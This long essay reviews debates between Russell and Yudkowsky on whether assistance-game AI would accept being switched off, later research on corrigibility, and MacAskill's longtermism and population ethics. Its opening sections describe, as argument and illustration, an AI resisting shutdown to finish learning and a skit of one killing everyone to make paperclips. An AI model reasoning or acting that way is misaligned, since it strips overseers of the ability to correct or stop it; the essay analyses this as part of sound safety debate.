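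The outcome is worth 1 if the AI fills the world with the right thing and 0 if it fills it with the wrong one. With two equally likely theories, acting on either is worth a half on average, and so is the mixture. If the AI lets itself be turned off, the humans will pursue what they really want. They may be clumsier than the AI, but it should let them turn it off as long as they would do more than half as well as an AI with the right theory. If the AI has many theories left instead of two, its own guess is worth far less, so it should defer even to much clumsier humans.

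MIRI replied that the AI could also refuse to be turned off, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. This option is worth 1. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, the article that Alexander was explaining, is named for the point at which the machine has learned all it can and has no further reason to defer. A clever enough machine would resist before then, because it could foresee that it would one day finish learning and that being turned off would prevent this.

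Arbital also considers a fix, which is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the truth by watching people. This fails because the AI's reason for deferring was that people know what they want and act accordingly, which means it can learn from their behaviour.

Alexander turned the argument into a skit. Some humans have built an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences, but the only one it has picked up is their favourite colour. It plans to tile the universe with paperclips in that colour, which it guesses is blue. When they try to shut it down, it resists. They point out that if it goes ahead it will never be sure it chose the right colour, whereas they would fill the universe with good things, many of them in that colour. Since it cares more about colour than paperclips, they argue, it should let them shut it down. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it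 kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

Once he had written this, Alexander felt silly for having taken so long to understand the argument. He admits that using an AI that gets almost everything wrong seems like cheating, but says the reasoning is the same if the AI is only 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, wrong about human preferences. It still expects to do better by its own standards if nobody turns it off.

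### Russell's answers

Alexander hoped that the post would start a debate, and he did get a short one, which he printed. Russell had three main objections.

Russell first responded to the claim that nobody knows how to build a machine that plays an assistance game. He said this is true only of deep learning. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, combines a learned network with a conventional search through possible moves, and future AI might also include parts that engineers can program directly. Yudkowsky granted some of this but said the approach worked only where programmers could define the goal exactly, as in a board game. They can reward a machine for making a webcam image look a certain way, but they don't know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger so far, since the leading AI systems of 2026 still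 depend on deep learning.

Russell also rejected the complaint that he had only moved the problem up a level. He said that if somebody asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, giving a method for finding square roots and proving that it works isn't an evasion. Yudkowsky agreed, because a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, so finding one would be real progress towards a sovereign. But he thought that if the rule was slightly wrong, the machine still wouldn't let anyone fix it.

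Russell's last objection was that the machine would let itself be turned off, for the reasons in the 2016 paper. He argued that it starts from a weak prior and converges on the truth, and that while it can still learn more, it acts cautiously and asks permission. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point. Yudkowsky was right on this narrow question, and the paper Russell co-authored had already given the reason. Its theorem covers a robot whose only source of information is the person at the switch.

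Russell's better reply was that MIRI's example worked only because the AI's prior was absurd. It gave some probability to people wanting a universe full of paperclips in one of three colours, and none to their wanting anything else. With a sensible prior, the AI would avoid that outcome. If it ended up 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would manage on their own, so nobody would need to switch it off. Yudkowsky didn't believe that anybody could write a prior that would get the AI that close. He thinks that with any rule people now know how to state, the AI's estimate of human values would still be far off when it finished learning, and that the AI would destroy everything of value by acting on it.

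Alexander declined to pick a winner between Russell and Yudkowsky, who both knew much more than he did. He said only that the crux seemed to be whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of what humans want that nobody could correct. Everything Russell wrote made sense to him if that was impossible, and everything Yudkowsky wrote made sense if it was possible.

That is a fair statement of the main disagreement, and the weekday price of paperclips in Alexander's 2020 review illustrates it. A robot that had never considered that prices might depend on the weekday would settle on 80 cents, run out of useful things to learn, and stop listening to its owner's complaints on Mondays. Russell can answer that designers should widen the prior, but the machine also needs a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. If it assumes that people always do what they want, every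 extra day it spends watching Alexander at his desk makes it surer that he enjoys deleting paragraphs. Even if a machine's prior includes the right theory, more evidence can still move it away from that theory.

So an assistance game gives people a working off switch as long as the machine is still learning what they want and can't learn it faster by getting around them. This is useful, particularly with early, weak machines, whose mistakes people can still catch. But it doesn't protect people from a powerful machine with a bad prior, which is the kind they would most want to turn off. Russell's proposal makes sense as a way to get a machine's values right, but MIRI's objection shows that it can't also protect people if those values turn out wrong.

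Rohin Shah, a CHAI graduate who started the newsletter that Alexander had linked in 2020, has defended assistance games along these lines. He isn't troubled that a machine that had truly learned what people want might refuse to be turned off. He compares it to parents who care about their toddler and don't kill themselves when he wishes them dead in a rage. He accepts that the machine would end up pursuing one fixed goal. He argues that people distrust fixed goals because they expect to get them wrong, but a machine with the whole future ahead of it would have good reason to spend a thousand years learning one more fact about what people want, if there were even a small chance that the fact mattered a great deal. He also doubts that a slightly wrong account of human behaviour would lead a machine to conclude that people don't mind being murdered, since there's so much evidence that they do.

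But Shah's defence covers only machines whose designers got the prior and the account of human behaviour right, and he says nobody knows how to do this. He thinks of assistance games as a kind of mathematical poetry that expresses what people want from an AI without telling anyone how to build it. He doesn't work on them himself. They need explicit probabilities over an enormous range of possible human wants, and he expects very capable AI to arrive through deep learning before anyone has a good technique for that. When a CHAI graduate student informally surveyed people there, about two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell, the centre's founder.

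In the post, Alexander still presents the proposal as a serious attempt by people who understand the danger, and he doesn't say he was wrong in 2020 or take back his gratitude to Russell. But the post undermines his story about the dog. In the review, the AI stayed still and was happy to be turned off. The post raises the possibility that it might instead keep him away from the switch, find out exactly what he likes about dogs, and then go ahead with whatever its programmers had mistakenly led it to conclude. Alexander had presented the off switch as a problem that Russell's approach solved, but by October 2022 he was treating it as an open question that he didn't feel able to judge.

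### Assistance games since 2022

Exact solutions have always been hard to compute. The 2016 researchers had shown that the two players' problem reduces to one for a single planner who can't see everything, but that planner still had far too many options to consider. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows what she wants. They could then solve larger games, and in the solutions the human taught and the robot understood that she was teaching. They also no longer had to assume she was perfectly rational.

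*AssistanceZero* (2025) took this much further, in the video game Minecraft. The assistant has to help a simulated person build a structure from a plan that only the person can see. Earlier researchers had mostly allowed for a handful of possible goals, but here there are about 10^400. The assistant trained with a program that imitated human players, and the researchers tested it on structures it hadn't met in training. On average, the pair finished about 80 per cent of the structure. The assistant contributed about 27 per cent of it, more than an assistant trained with a carefully tuned version of a standard reinforcement-learning method. This is good evidence that modern learning techniques can work for at least some assistance games. It isn't evidence about the prior, because the researchers decided what counted as a goal, and Minecraft structures are much easier to list than human wants.

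The exact solution remains out of reach in general, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, but they found a class of games in which it can be reached. When a person has several equally good ways to start a task, she can choose the one that reveals her goal, and a robot that expects this can work out the goal in a single step. A robot that assumes she is merely getting on with the task can't make that inference, however well it reasons. They tested this with a simple block-building task, which is far from anything a superintelligence would do. The same insight applies in the office supplies example, where the robot learned more from one paperclip and one staple than it would have from two staples.

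In the 2016 off-switch game, the human knew exactly what the action was worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes this so that neither player sees the whole situation and each has different information. In one example, a machine has downloaded a software update and knows whether it's the version for new computers or old ones. Its owner knows only whether her computer is new or old. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't communicate. The new version is worth +10 on a new computer and −1 on an old one. The old version is worth +10 on an old computer and −20 on a new one.

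If the machine always asks before installing, an owner with a new computer weighs +10 against −20 and refuses, while an owner with an old computer weighs −1 against +10 and agrees. The average payoff is 2.25. It rises to 4.75 if the machine installs the new version without asking and asks only about the old one, because the owner can then infer from being asked which version it is. So even when a machine has exactly the same goals as its owner, and she never reasons badly, the best plan can have it act without giving her the chance to say no. The guarantee in the 2016 theorem required the owner to know the value of the action as well as to judge it correctly.

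One response is to stop relying on uncertainty to keep machines obedient. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and partly hidden information. He gives the machine five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task well. The machine never trades a higher goal for a lower one, so it would keep deferring even if it became sure that it knew best. But engineers would have to train a system to have those five goals in that order, and MIRI said nobody knew how to train in a chosen goal, even one as simple as making paperclips.

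## What We Owe the Future: does longtermism change what anyone should do?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a hiker who breaks a bottle on a trail should care about whoever might step on the glass, however far in the future. He concludes that people alive today have obligations to the 50 quadrillion who may come after them. Alexander finds this less strange than it sounds, since people already plant trees for their grandchildren, and engineers try to build nuclear waste stores that won't crack for ten thousand years. To show why the number might matter, he imagines a counsellor who can spend her life making any one foreign country richer and happier. She would pick India over Andorra because far more people live there, and Alexander compares the future to a country of 50 quadrillion people.

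The number of possible future people is so large that it can seem to justify anything. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven makes it sensible to live as a believer, and longtermists can sound as if they too think an enormous prize makes up for a negligible chance of winning it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests MacAskill would answer that longtermists are talking about something like a 1 per cent chance of affecting all those people, rather than a 0.000001 per cent chance, and that high stakes alone don't make an argument Pascalian.

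The 1 per cent is Alexander's own number, and he doesn't say whose chance it is. In 2022 some effective altruists hoped that $1 billion could cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, somebody who gives $1 million has about a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. That is far below 1 per cent, though the gift may still be reasonable, just as airlines pay for maintenance even though any single flight is very unlikely to crash. Piper knew that MacAskill didn't believe in chasing minute chances, but she thought his book encouraged it, because he writes so compellingly about the size of the future and so little about the odds of changing it.

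### Progress, survival and trajectory change

MacAskill offers three ways to affect the far future. Alexander first explains why the naive case for progress fails. After ten thousand years, an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would be 10^86 times richer, and one growing by 3 per cent 10^128 times richer, but by his count humanity could only ever reach about 10^67 atoms. MacAskill worries instead that growth will stop, because each person now adds less to technology than before and population growth is slowing around the world. A society that isn't growing might fight over what it has and stay stuck for millennia, with nuclear weapons and engineered plagues and no real defence against either. So longtermists might want to speed up technology, as long as they speed up the defences and not the weapons, though Alexander remarks that nobody is ever sure which they are speeding up.

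The case for prioritising human survival rests on Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nine billion people and one that kills all ten billion. But MacAskill thinks it would be hard to kill everybody. Greenland would be fine even under the worst plausible warming, and New Zealand would escape most of a nuclear winter and might hold out against a plague. He admits to playing down biological weapons, because al-Qaeda apparently started a programme after reading alarming Western articles about them. He also expects that survivors could rebuild if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people. In Hiroshima, a bank 380 metres from the blast centre reopened within two days.

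His main doubt is about coal, because the first industrial revolution ran on deposits near the surface and people have already burned most of those. He wants people to leave the rest in the ground, partly for the climate and partly for anyone who has to industrialize again.

Trajectory change means putting society on a better course that then lasts. Muslims still follow Muhammad's ban on pork, and Confucius still influences China. MacAskill thinks values and institutions are easy to change at some moments and very hard to change afterwards. A slightly better speech at the Constitutional Convention might have given the United States a different Senate, but almost nobody expects to abolish the Senate now. He thinks the world may now be at a moment when change is easier, because today's fast growth can't last long and because AI may lock in whatever values people hold when it arrives.

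### Abolition, and what to lock in now

Alexander objected that Muhammad and Confucius couldn't see how their influence would spread and might not be happy with the results. He wanted an example of people who aimed at a particular change, achieved it and made it permanent.

MacAskill's example is the abolition of slavery. As far as anyone can tell, the first abolitionist was Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker. He convinced some other Quakers, who convinced some of the British. Britain then acted against its own interests, paying slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and spending nearly 2 per cent of its national income for sixty years on suppressing the trade. This is good evidence that economic change alone didn't end slavery. Alexander accepts that the campaigners ended it sooner, but he isn't sure that they changed the long-term outcome,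 because other people might have taken up the cause if they had failed. MacAskill admits that scholars still disagree about this.

Piper's criticism holds whatever the historians decide. Even if slavery would have lasted centuries longer without abolition, MacAskill's case rests on effects over millennia. She calls abolition an astonishing humanitarian triumph, but it was justified mostly by what it did for enslaved people then alive and for their children and grandchildren. Someone with no interest in the distant future would have had every reason to support it.

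Alexander also complained that MacAskill says little in the book about what to lock in now. Slavery came to America gradually, and Alexander thinks a few court cases in the 1600s could have stopped it or made it much less severe, with far less harm than a civil war. He asks what is at that stage today. MacAskill recommends "moral entrepreneurship" (looking for moral truths that people have missed) and "moral exploration" (trying out different systems in different places). Alexander was disappointed and suggested opposing octopus farming before the industry grows strong enough to defend itself. This is sensible, but anyone who cares about the octopuses alive in the next few years would suggest it too.

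### How the book treats an AI takeover

AI is the most obvious way for values to become permanent. Alexander suggests that dictators might use AI to build states nobody could overthrow, or that AI that benefits everyone might make dictatorship impossible. He also considers the possibility that machines might rule, in which case their benevolence would depend on how well people had designed them.

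MacAskill focuses mostly on the people who would control AI. Piper notes that, in a footnote, he puts the chance of losing control to AI this century at around 3 per cent. She says most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic. MacAskill thinks it much more likely that people will learn how to set an AI's goals and then give it the parochial values of the twenty-first century.

This disagreement affects nearly everything MacAskill recommends. If he's right, improving people's values before the machines arrive could matter for as long as the machines last. Piper expects people to fail earlier, because they won't know how to set the machines' goals at all. In that case, she argues, better human values wouldn't help, because the machines wouldn't share them, and the priority is making sure humanity has a future.

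Alexander doesn't mention MacAskill's 3 per cent estimate of the risk from AI, although his main objection to the book depends on that risk being large. The objection would still hold at 3 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 240 million expected deaths.

### "You and everyone you know"

Alexander's main objection is that longtermism rarely gives different advice from near-termism. He had already made the case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022, and he quotes much of it in the review. Longtermists ask people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 and then ask them to work on AI. But if you're under about 50, he writes, AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The same goes for other causes that people call longtermist, because most projects on pandemics and nuclear war aim to prevent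 disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. When he talks to people who aren't philosophers, he would rather start with the danger, because they can accept it without first accepting a controversial theory. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued along similar lines in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

Alexander admits some exceptions. A longtermist might fund tiny improvements in growth that compound over centuries. Or suppose somebody could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kall all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a near-termist has no preference, while a longtermist much prefers to prevent the war. Alexander says nobody gets this choice in practice, and he had to make the poverty relief certain for the two options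 to come out equal.

He relied on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, for the danger to the reader's own generation. In a 2020 report known as *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when people would be able to afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. These numbers were out of date when the review appeared, because she had moved her median to about 2040 earlier that August.

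AI 2027, the scenario Alexander helped write in 2025, puts the danger sooner still. All these dates fall within the lifetimes of most people alive now, as Alexander's argument requires, but they don't show how likely AI is to kill anyone or how much money it would take to make AI safer.

### What it costs to save a life

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Alexander on AI 2027, was suspicious of the idea that people should have the same top priority whether or not they care about future generations. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) therefore ignored future people and estimated what it costs to save one present life, or do an equal amount of good, by different means. His estimates were $375 for work on AI, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for the best global health charities.

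These figures are very rough. For AI, Lifland took an old guess from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could cut the risk by 1 per cent. He assumed 30 years of spending and an initial risk of 10 per cent, so $3 billion would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and save eight million of eight billion people. For pandemics, he started with a published estimate that worked out at about $104,000 per life, and divided it by roughly a hundred because the researchers had called it conservative. The animal figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts. Lifland concluded that the causes were too close for a near-termist to be confident of putting extinction first.

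Alexander answered in the comments that he couldn't see which decision the exercise was meant to inform. An ordinary person choosing between working to keep everyone she loves alive and working to get chickens bigger cages, he argued, wouldn't use a table to decide. The effective altruism movement spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined, so it wasn't following near-termist calculations either. A perfect philosopher would have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether human extinction would be good because it would end factory farming. His own longtermism, he wrote, came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

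In the review, Alexander correctly repeated that AI still came first in Lifland's near-termist ranking, with only animal welfare close behind. But the estimates are too uncertain to support a ranking.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion and cares only about the eight billion people alive today. The money will probably make no difference, but it has a small chance of saving everybody, so on average it saves some lives.

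| Cut in extinction risk | Present lives saved, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.003 percentage points | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |

The alternative is to give the money to charities that hand out malaria nets, vitamin A and the like. GiveWell (2021), which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates in its November 2025 update that its top recommendations saved a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average from 2022 to 2024. At 0.01 points, the donor should fund work on extinction, which is about three or four times cheaper per life saved. At 0.001 points she should buy the nets, and at around 0.003 it hardly matters which she chooses. Nobody can tell which of these cases is the real one. A one in a million cut in the risk for $30 million is the same break-even point, and Alexander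 had argued in the forum post that the money could probably do "much better". Lifland replied that this wasn't obvious at all.

A longtermist has a much easier decision. Even at 0.001 points, the donation adds 500 billion people to the expected population of the future, at a fifth of a cent each. She would pay for both rows at the ends of the table. (This assumes it's good to bring extra happy people into existence, which Alexander denies.)

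Other comments on Lifland's post made the near-termist case look weaker. One pointed out that his range for general work on extinction, $125 to $1,250 per life, came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can buy safety at that price. Another said that a disaster in 2090 would kill far fewer of the eight billion people alive today, because many of them will have died by then. This matters less if AI is dangerous in the 2030s. A third, who had covered the question in the 80,000 Hours newsletter, thought the first percentage point of risk reduction might cost $10 billion and the next over $100 billion. So a movement that keeps spending on AI will eventually reach the bottom row. GiveWell's charities also get more expensive, but they start from much better evidence.

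Alexander can answer this, because he thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. To justify the bottom row, he only has to think it two to four times as bad as eight billion separate deaths. Most people would probably agree with that, and it doesn't depend on a figure like 50 quadrillion. But it is a view about the future, and Lifland pointed out that Alexander's original post hadn't mentioned it. Lifland said that people recruited to work on these risks deserve to hear that it's a large part of the reason. Alexander was right that an ordinary concern for humanity's survival supports most of the longtermists' priorities, but he was wrong to suggest that a strict near-termist would reach them too.

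### Where longtermists should act differently

Alexander concluded that MacAskill must take Lifland's side, or he wouldn't have written the book, but said he still didn't know which everyday questions longtermists and near-termists would answer differently. One answer, at least for donors, is the cost per life. Another comes from Parfit. Somebody who counts only present lives thinks a plague that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99 per cent, so she has little reason to pay for refuges or save coal for the survivors. A longtermist might think these are among the most important things to spend money on.

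They could also disagree about how fast to build AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well, and that waiting ten years would cut the chance of it killing everyone from 10 per cent to 9. Waiting would save about 75 million of the people now alive, on average, but around 600 million would die in the meantime. A near-termist who believed all this should wait only if the delay cut the risk by at least about seven points. A longtermist would wait for a cut of one point, or much less. The example depends on a very optimistic view of what superintelligence could do, but some people who build AI hold that view.

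MacAskill had warned of this in a long comment under Alexander's forum post. He wrote that people who heard only about the danger might decide that the benefits to their own generation were worth a small risk, and become "AI-accelerationists". He also worried that if AI progress slowed down, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would move on to something else. That worry looks less pressing now, since progress has sped up. The book defends only the claim that protecting future generations is *a* key priority, and he conceded that the stronger claim, that it is *the* key priority, would recommend the same actions most of the time. He didn't think that near-termists and longtermists agreed on what was best to do, but he allowed that other people might see it differently.

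### MacAskill's turn to AI

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Alexander on how soon this matters. He told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI able to speed up research could fit a century of technological progress into about a decade. Their list of "grand challenges" starts with AI takeover and also includes new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. They don't think people can always leave these problems for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve, because some of the problems will arrive before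 it does, and some chances to act will close early.

MacAskill (2025) also gives a better answer to Alexander's question in *Introducing Better Futures* than he did in the book. He separates surviving, which means avoiding extinction or a permanent loss of control, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if people survive. He thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but he expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than a tenth as good as the best one it could achieve. If those figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing every threat to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent of the maximum. Making any surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8 to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

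MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a related argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* against Bostrom's principle that impartial altruists should make reducing existential risk their only priority. They say the principle would be right if nearly every possible future were either superb or close to worthless, but that people can also influence which values, institutions and distributions of power last.

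So longtermists and near-termists could disagree. A near-termist who wants to avoid being killed by AI has no particular reason to care how her distant descendants divide up the galaxy. But both have reason to support MacAskill's suggestion to stop small groups from using AI to seize power, because neither would want to live under such a group. His other suggestions, such as rules for the use of space, are harder to justify by their benefits to people alive today. He has also become much more specific than he was in 2022. The articles on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page from the first half of 2026 cover what an international project to build advanced AI should look like, what character AI systems should have, and whether to make them averse to risk.

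The factor of 36 depends almost entirely on the guess that a surviving future would be only a tenth as good as it could be. If it would be nine-tenths as good, guaranteeing survival adds 18 per cent and perfecting the future only 8, so survival matters more than twice as much. Somebody content with a few billion very happy people, as Alexander says he would be, might well choose nine-tenths. A large problem also isn't a priority if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and says it's why he isn't confident that work on flourishing should come ahead of work on survival. Piper raised a similar question about the book in 2022, asking how many people who tried to improve the distant future had succeeded and how many had failed.

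## What We Owe the Future: refusing the Repugnant Conclusion

Adding 500 billion people to the expected future is worthwhile only if it's good for those people to exist. MacAskill spends a chapter arguing that it is, and Alexander has less patience with this chapter than with any other. On Astral Codex Ten he compares moral philosophers to muggers. In his story, a philosopher jumps out of the bushes and demands your wallet. When you refuse, he asks whether drowning kittens is worse than petting them, and you agree that it is. He then proves that anyone who believes this and keeps the wallet must allocate all the value in the world to geese.

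### The happy child

The argument starts with a child whose whole life would be torture. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to have this child. By symmetry, it seems good to have a child who would be happy every second, use no resources and make nobody else's life worse. The same intuition makes ten billion happy people seem better than ten million equally happy ones, as long as there's plenty of room.

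MacAskill also gives a more formal version of the argument. He imagines a medical condition so bad that it would be wrong to have a child who had it, then makes it gradually milder until having the child is exactly neutral. Having a healthy child is better than having a child with this milder condition, which is why pregnant women correct vitamin deficiencies. If having the child with the milder condition is exactly as good as having no child, then having a healthy child is better than having no child.

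This works only if "neutral" means "exactly as good as". Some philosophers think that two options can be on a par, so that neither is better and a small improvement to one doesn't make it the better one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in a comment under *Population Ethics Meets Genetic Enhancement*, a critic's post about Alexander's views. Someone can be indifferent about adding happy lives and still always prefer that any life she adds be happier.

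One of Alexander's readers similarly suggested that losing a game of Civilization and visiting a fairly interesting museum might seem about equally good, but that winning the game isn't clearly better than the museum. In a follow-up post on readers' comments, Alexander called this fascinating but doubted it. He thought the options only seemed on a par because he was bad at estimating how much he'd enjoy them. He therefore turned down one of the better ways to resist the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

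### From five billion people to a trillion

The Repugnant Conclusion is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Alexander presents the argument for it in steps, using a scale where 100 is the happiest anyone can be, 0 is not caring whether you live or die, and −100 is strongly wishing you had never been born.

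World A has five billion people at 100. World B has the same people plus five billion more at 80, who take nothing from the first group and perhaps live on another planet. B seems better than A. World C has ten billion people, all at 95. C seems better than B because it has a higher average and is more equal, and nobody in B had earned a better life than anyone else. Repeating these two steps leads to 20 billion people at 90, 40 billion at 85, and so on.

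| World | People | Level | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion |
| B | 10 billion | half at 100, half at 80 | 900 billion |
| C | 10 billion | 95 | 950 billion |
| Next | 20 billion | 90 | 1,800 billion |
| Next | 40 billion | 85 | 3,400 billion |
| Alexander's last world | 1 trillion | 0.01 | 10 billion |

The last row is wrong. Every step raises total happiness, so the chain can't end in a world with a fiftieth of the happiness it started with. At 0.01 each, it would take more than 50 trillion people to exceed World A's total. If Alexander had kept doubling the population and subtracting five points of happiness per person, he would have had about 1.3 quadrillion people at level 10. He also says at the end that the chain began with ten billion very happy people, but World A has five billion.

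The slip makes the illustration fail, since even a strict utilitarian would choose World A over the trillion people Alexander describes. It doesn't affect the argument, because Parfit asked only for "some much larger imaginable population", which could be a hundred trillion.

Alexander calls the people in the Repugnant Conclusion's huge population near-suicidal. MacAskill thinks this may be unfair, because people often avoid suicide out of stubbornness or moral conviction, so a life just above zero might be sort of okay. Parfit imagined such a life as Muzak and potatoes. *Please Do Fight the Hypothetical*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and ranks a world of trillions of people who on balance aren't suffering above the world as it is.

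In the follow-up post, Alexander used surveys that MacAskill cites to guess that about a tenth of people now live below zero. If so, the people in the last world might live roughly like an American on $15,000 a year. He didn't trust the figure much, and it didn't change his mind. He objects to making people sadder and poorer than they could have been in order to fit more of them in, however good their lives still are.

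### Thresholds and averages

One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to say that a new life is good only if it's above some critical level higher than zero. Alexander reports that MacAskill has a proof against this, and refers readers to the book for it. A numerical example shows the idea. If the critical level is 20, each new life counts by how far it is above or below 20. Three people at 10, who will be glad to be alive, count as a loss of 30. One person at −5, who will wish she had never been born, counts as a loss of 25. So on this view, it's better to create the one person than the three. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

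Another way is to say that a new life is good only if it raises the average. Alexander imagines five billion people in hell at −100. Adding five billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, and he thinks this is obviously bad. (One reader disagreed, and Alexander told him he should be in a museum.)

Average views don't reliably avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues make this point in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a 2021 joint statement that MacAskill signed. They point out that the conclusion comes back when the new lives are added to people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Alexander's five billion are in hell whatever anyone does. Adding five billion perfectly happy people raises the average to 0. Adding 100 trillion people at 0.01 raises it to about 0.005, so the average view prefers the 100 trillion.

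### Alexander's rule

Alexander's own answer is "Just don't create new people!" If he has to play the philosophy game, he says, it is always bad to create people whose lives are below zero, and neutral to slightly bad to create people whose lives are positive but below average. He admits this sort of implies that very poor people shouldn't have children, but he considers doing so a very minor sin, which the parents' joy more than makes up for.

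Unlike an average view, this one gives the right answer about hell, because the newcomers at −90 are below zero and creating them is bad whatever it does to the average. But it shares some faults with average views. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the review in an essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truth should bother with ethics, notes that under this view a couple would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before they could tell whether to have a baby.

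It also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that creating a person at 80 in World A is bad by only 0.1. Creating a thousand such people is then bad by 100, which is worse than creating one person at −50. Alexander could say that the lives at 80 are exactly neutral, but then he has little reason to object to World B.

*The standard person-affecting view doesn’t solve the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his rule doesn't stop the slide either. It changes the first step so that existing people gain something. World A is already at the top of the scale, so here it starts at 99. Someone offers to raise everybody to 100 and to create five billion people at 80 on another planet. If Alexander counts each newcomer as a loss of 0.1, the gain to existing people is ten times the total loss, and he should accept. He should then accept moving everyone to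 95, which raises the average and leaves twice as many people slightly worse off than the original five billion were at 99.

Repeating this takes him down to just above 0.1. The post rightly says this is hardly an escape. The slide stops at about the size of the loss he assigns to each new life, so if that loss is slight, he ends up very low. To stop at a comfortable 50, he would have to count each new person as a loss of about 50, which would make the Sadistic Conclusion far worse.

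In the follow-up post, after a reader pointed out the Sadistic Conclusion, Alexander changed the rule. Morality now forbids creating people below zero and "says nothing at all" about creating people above it. He would decide those cases by how he felt that day and how likely the choice was to lead to something terrible. This is close to what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that bad lives make the world worse but good ones don't make it better. Serious defenses of it include the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”*.

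The new rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but it no longer implies that World A is better than the crowded world at the end of the chain. *Population Ethics Meets Genetic Enhancement* points this out and adds a case where parents choose among several embryos, each of which would have a life worth living. A morality with no rules about such lives gives the parents no reason not to deliberately pick the least healthy. Chappell's point about parity answers the embryo case, since Alexander could say that the parents should pick the healthiest child if they have one at all, but it doesn't let him conclude that World A is better.

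Chappell's *Puzzles for Everyone* raises an objection to this kind of neutrality that is harder to answer. If happy new lives add nothing, a utopia that doesn't exist yet is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for the living could make up for there being no future generations. He asks readers who would choose the party to imagine that Cleopatra had made that choice.

Alexander says that all this is only a minor deviation from his intuitions, but other people's intuitions may differ. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, discusses an experiment in which nearly three-quarters of participants said there was a reason to create a person just because their life would be happy. Aaron argues that confounding factors make the experiment invalid. A researcher discussing *The Psychology of Population Ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum warns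 that people's answers to such questions are often inconsistent, depend on the wording, and change when they think harder. This is a reason not to rely much on anyone's first reaction, including Alexander's.

### Why no rule gets everything right

The reader who caught the Sadistic Conclusion had linked to a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, published in 2000. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who later signed the joint statement, had published another in 1989. These impossibility theorems show that no way of ranking populations can meet a few conditions that each seem too obvious to deny. By the reader's summary of Arrhenius's theorem, a theory has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, accept the Sadistic Conclusion, rank an unequal world above an equal one that is better on average, or give weight only to improving the worst life in existence.

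A small proof of this kind, on Alexander's scale, shows how the conditions conflict:

1. Compare 1,000 people at 90 with 999 people at 100 and one at −1. The second world seems at least as good, unless no gain to any number of people could make up for one slightly bad life. (Anyone who finds 999 too few can use a million.)
2. Replace the person at −1 with 100 million people at 0.01. This seems at least as good, unless it can be better to create somebody whose life is worse than nothing than to create people whose lives are worth living.
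3. Put everyone at 0.02 instead. The total and the average both go up, and everybody is equal.
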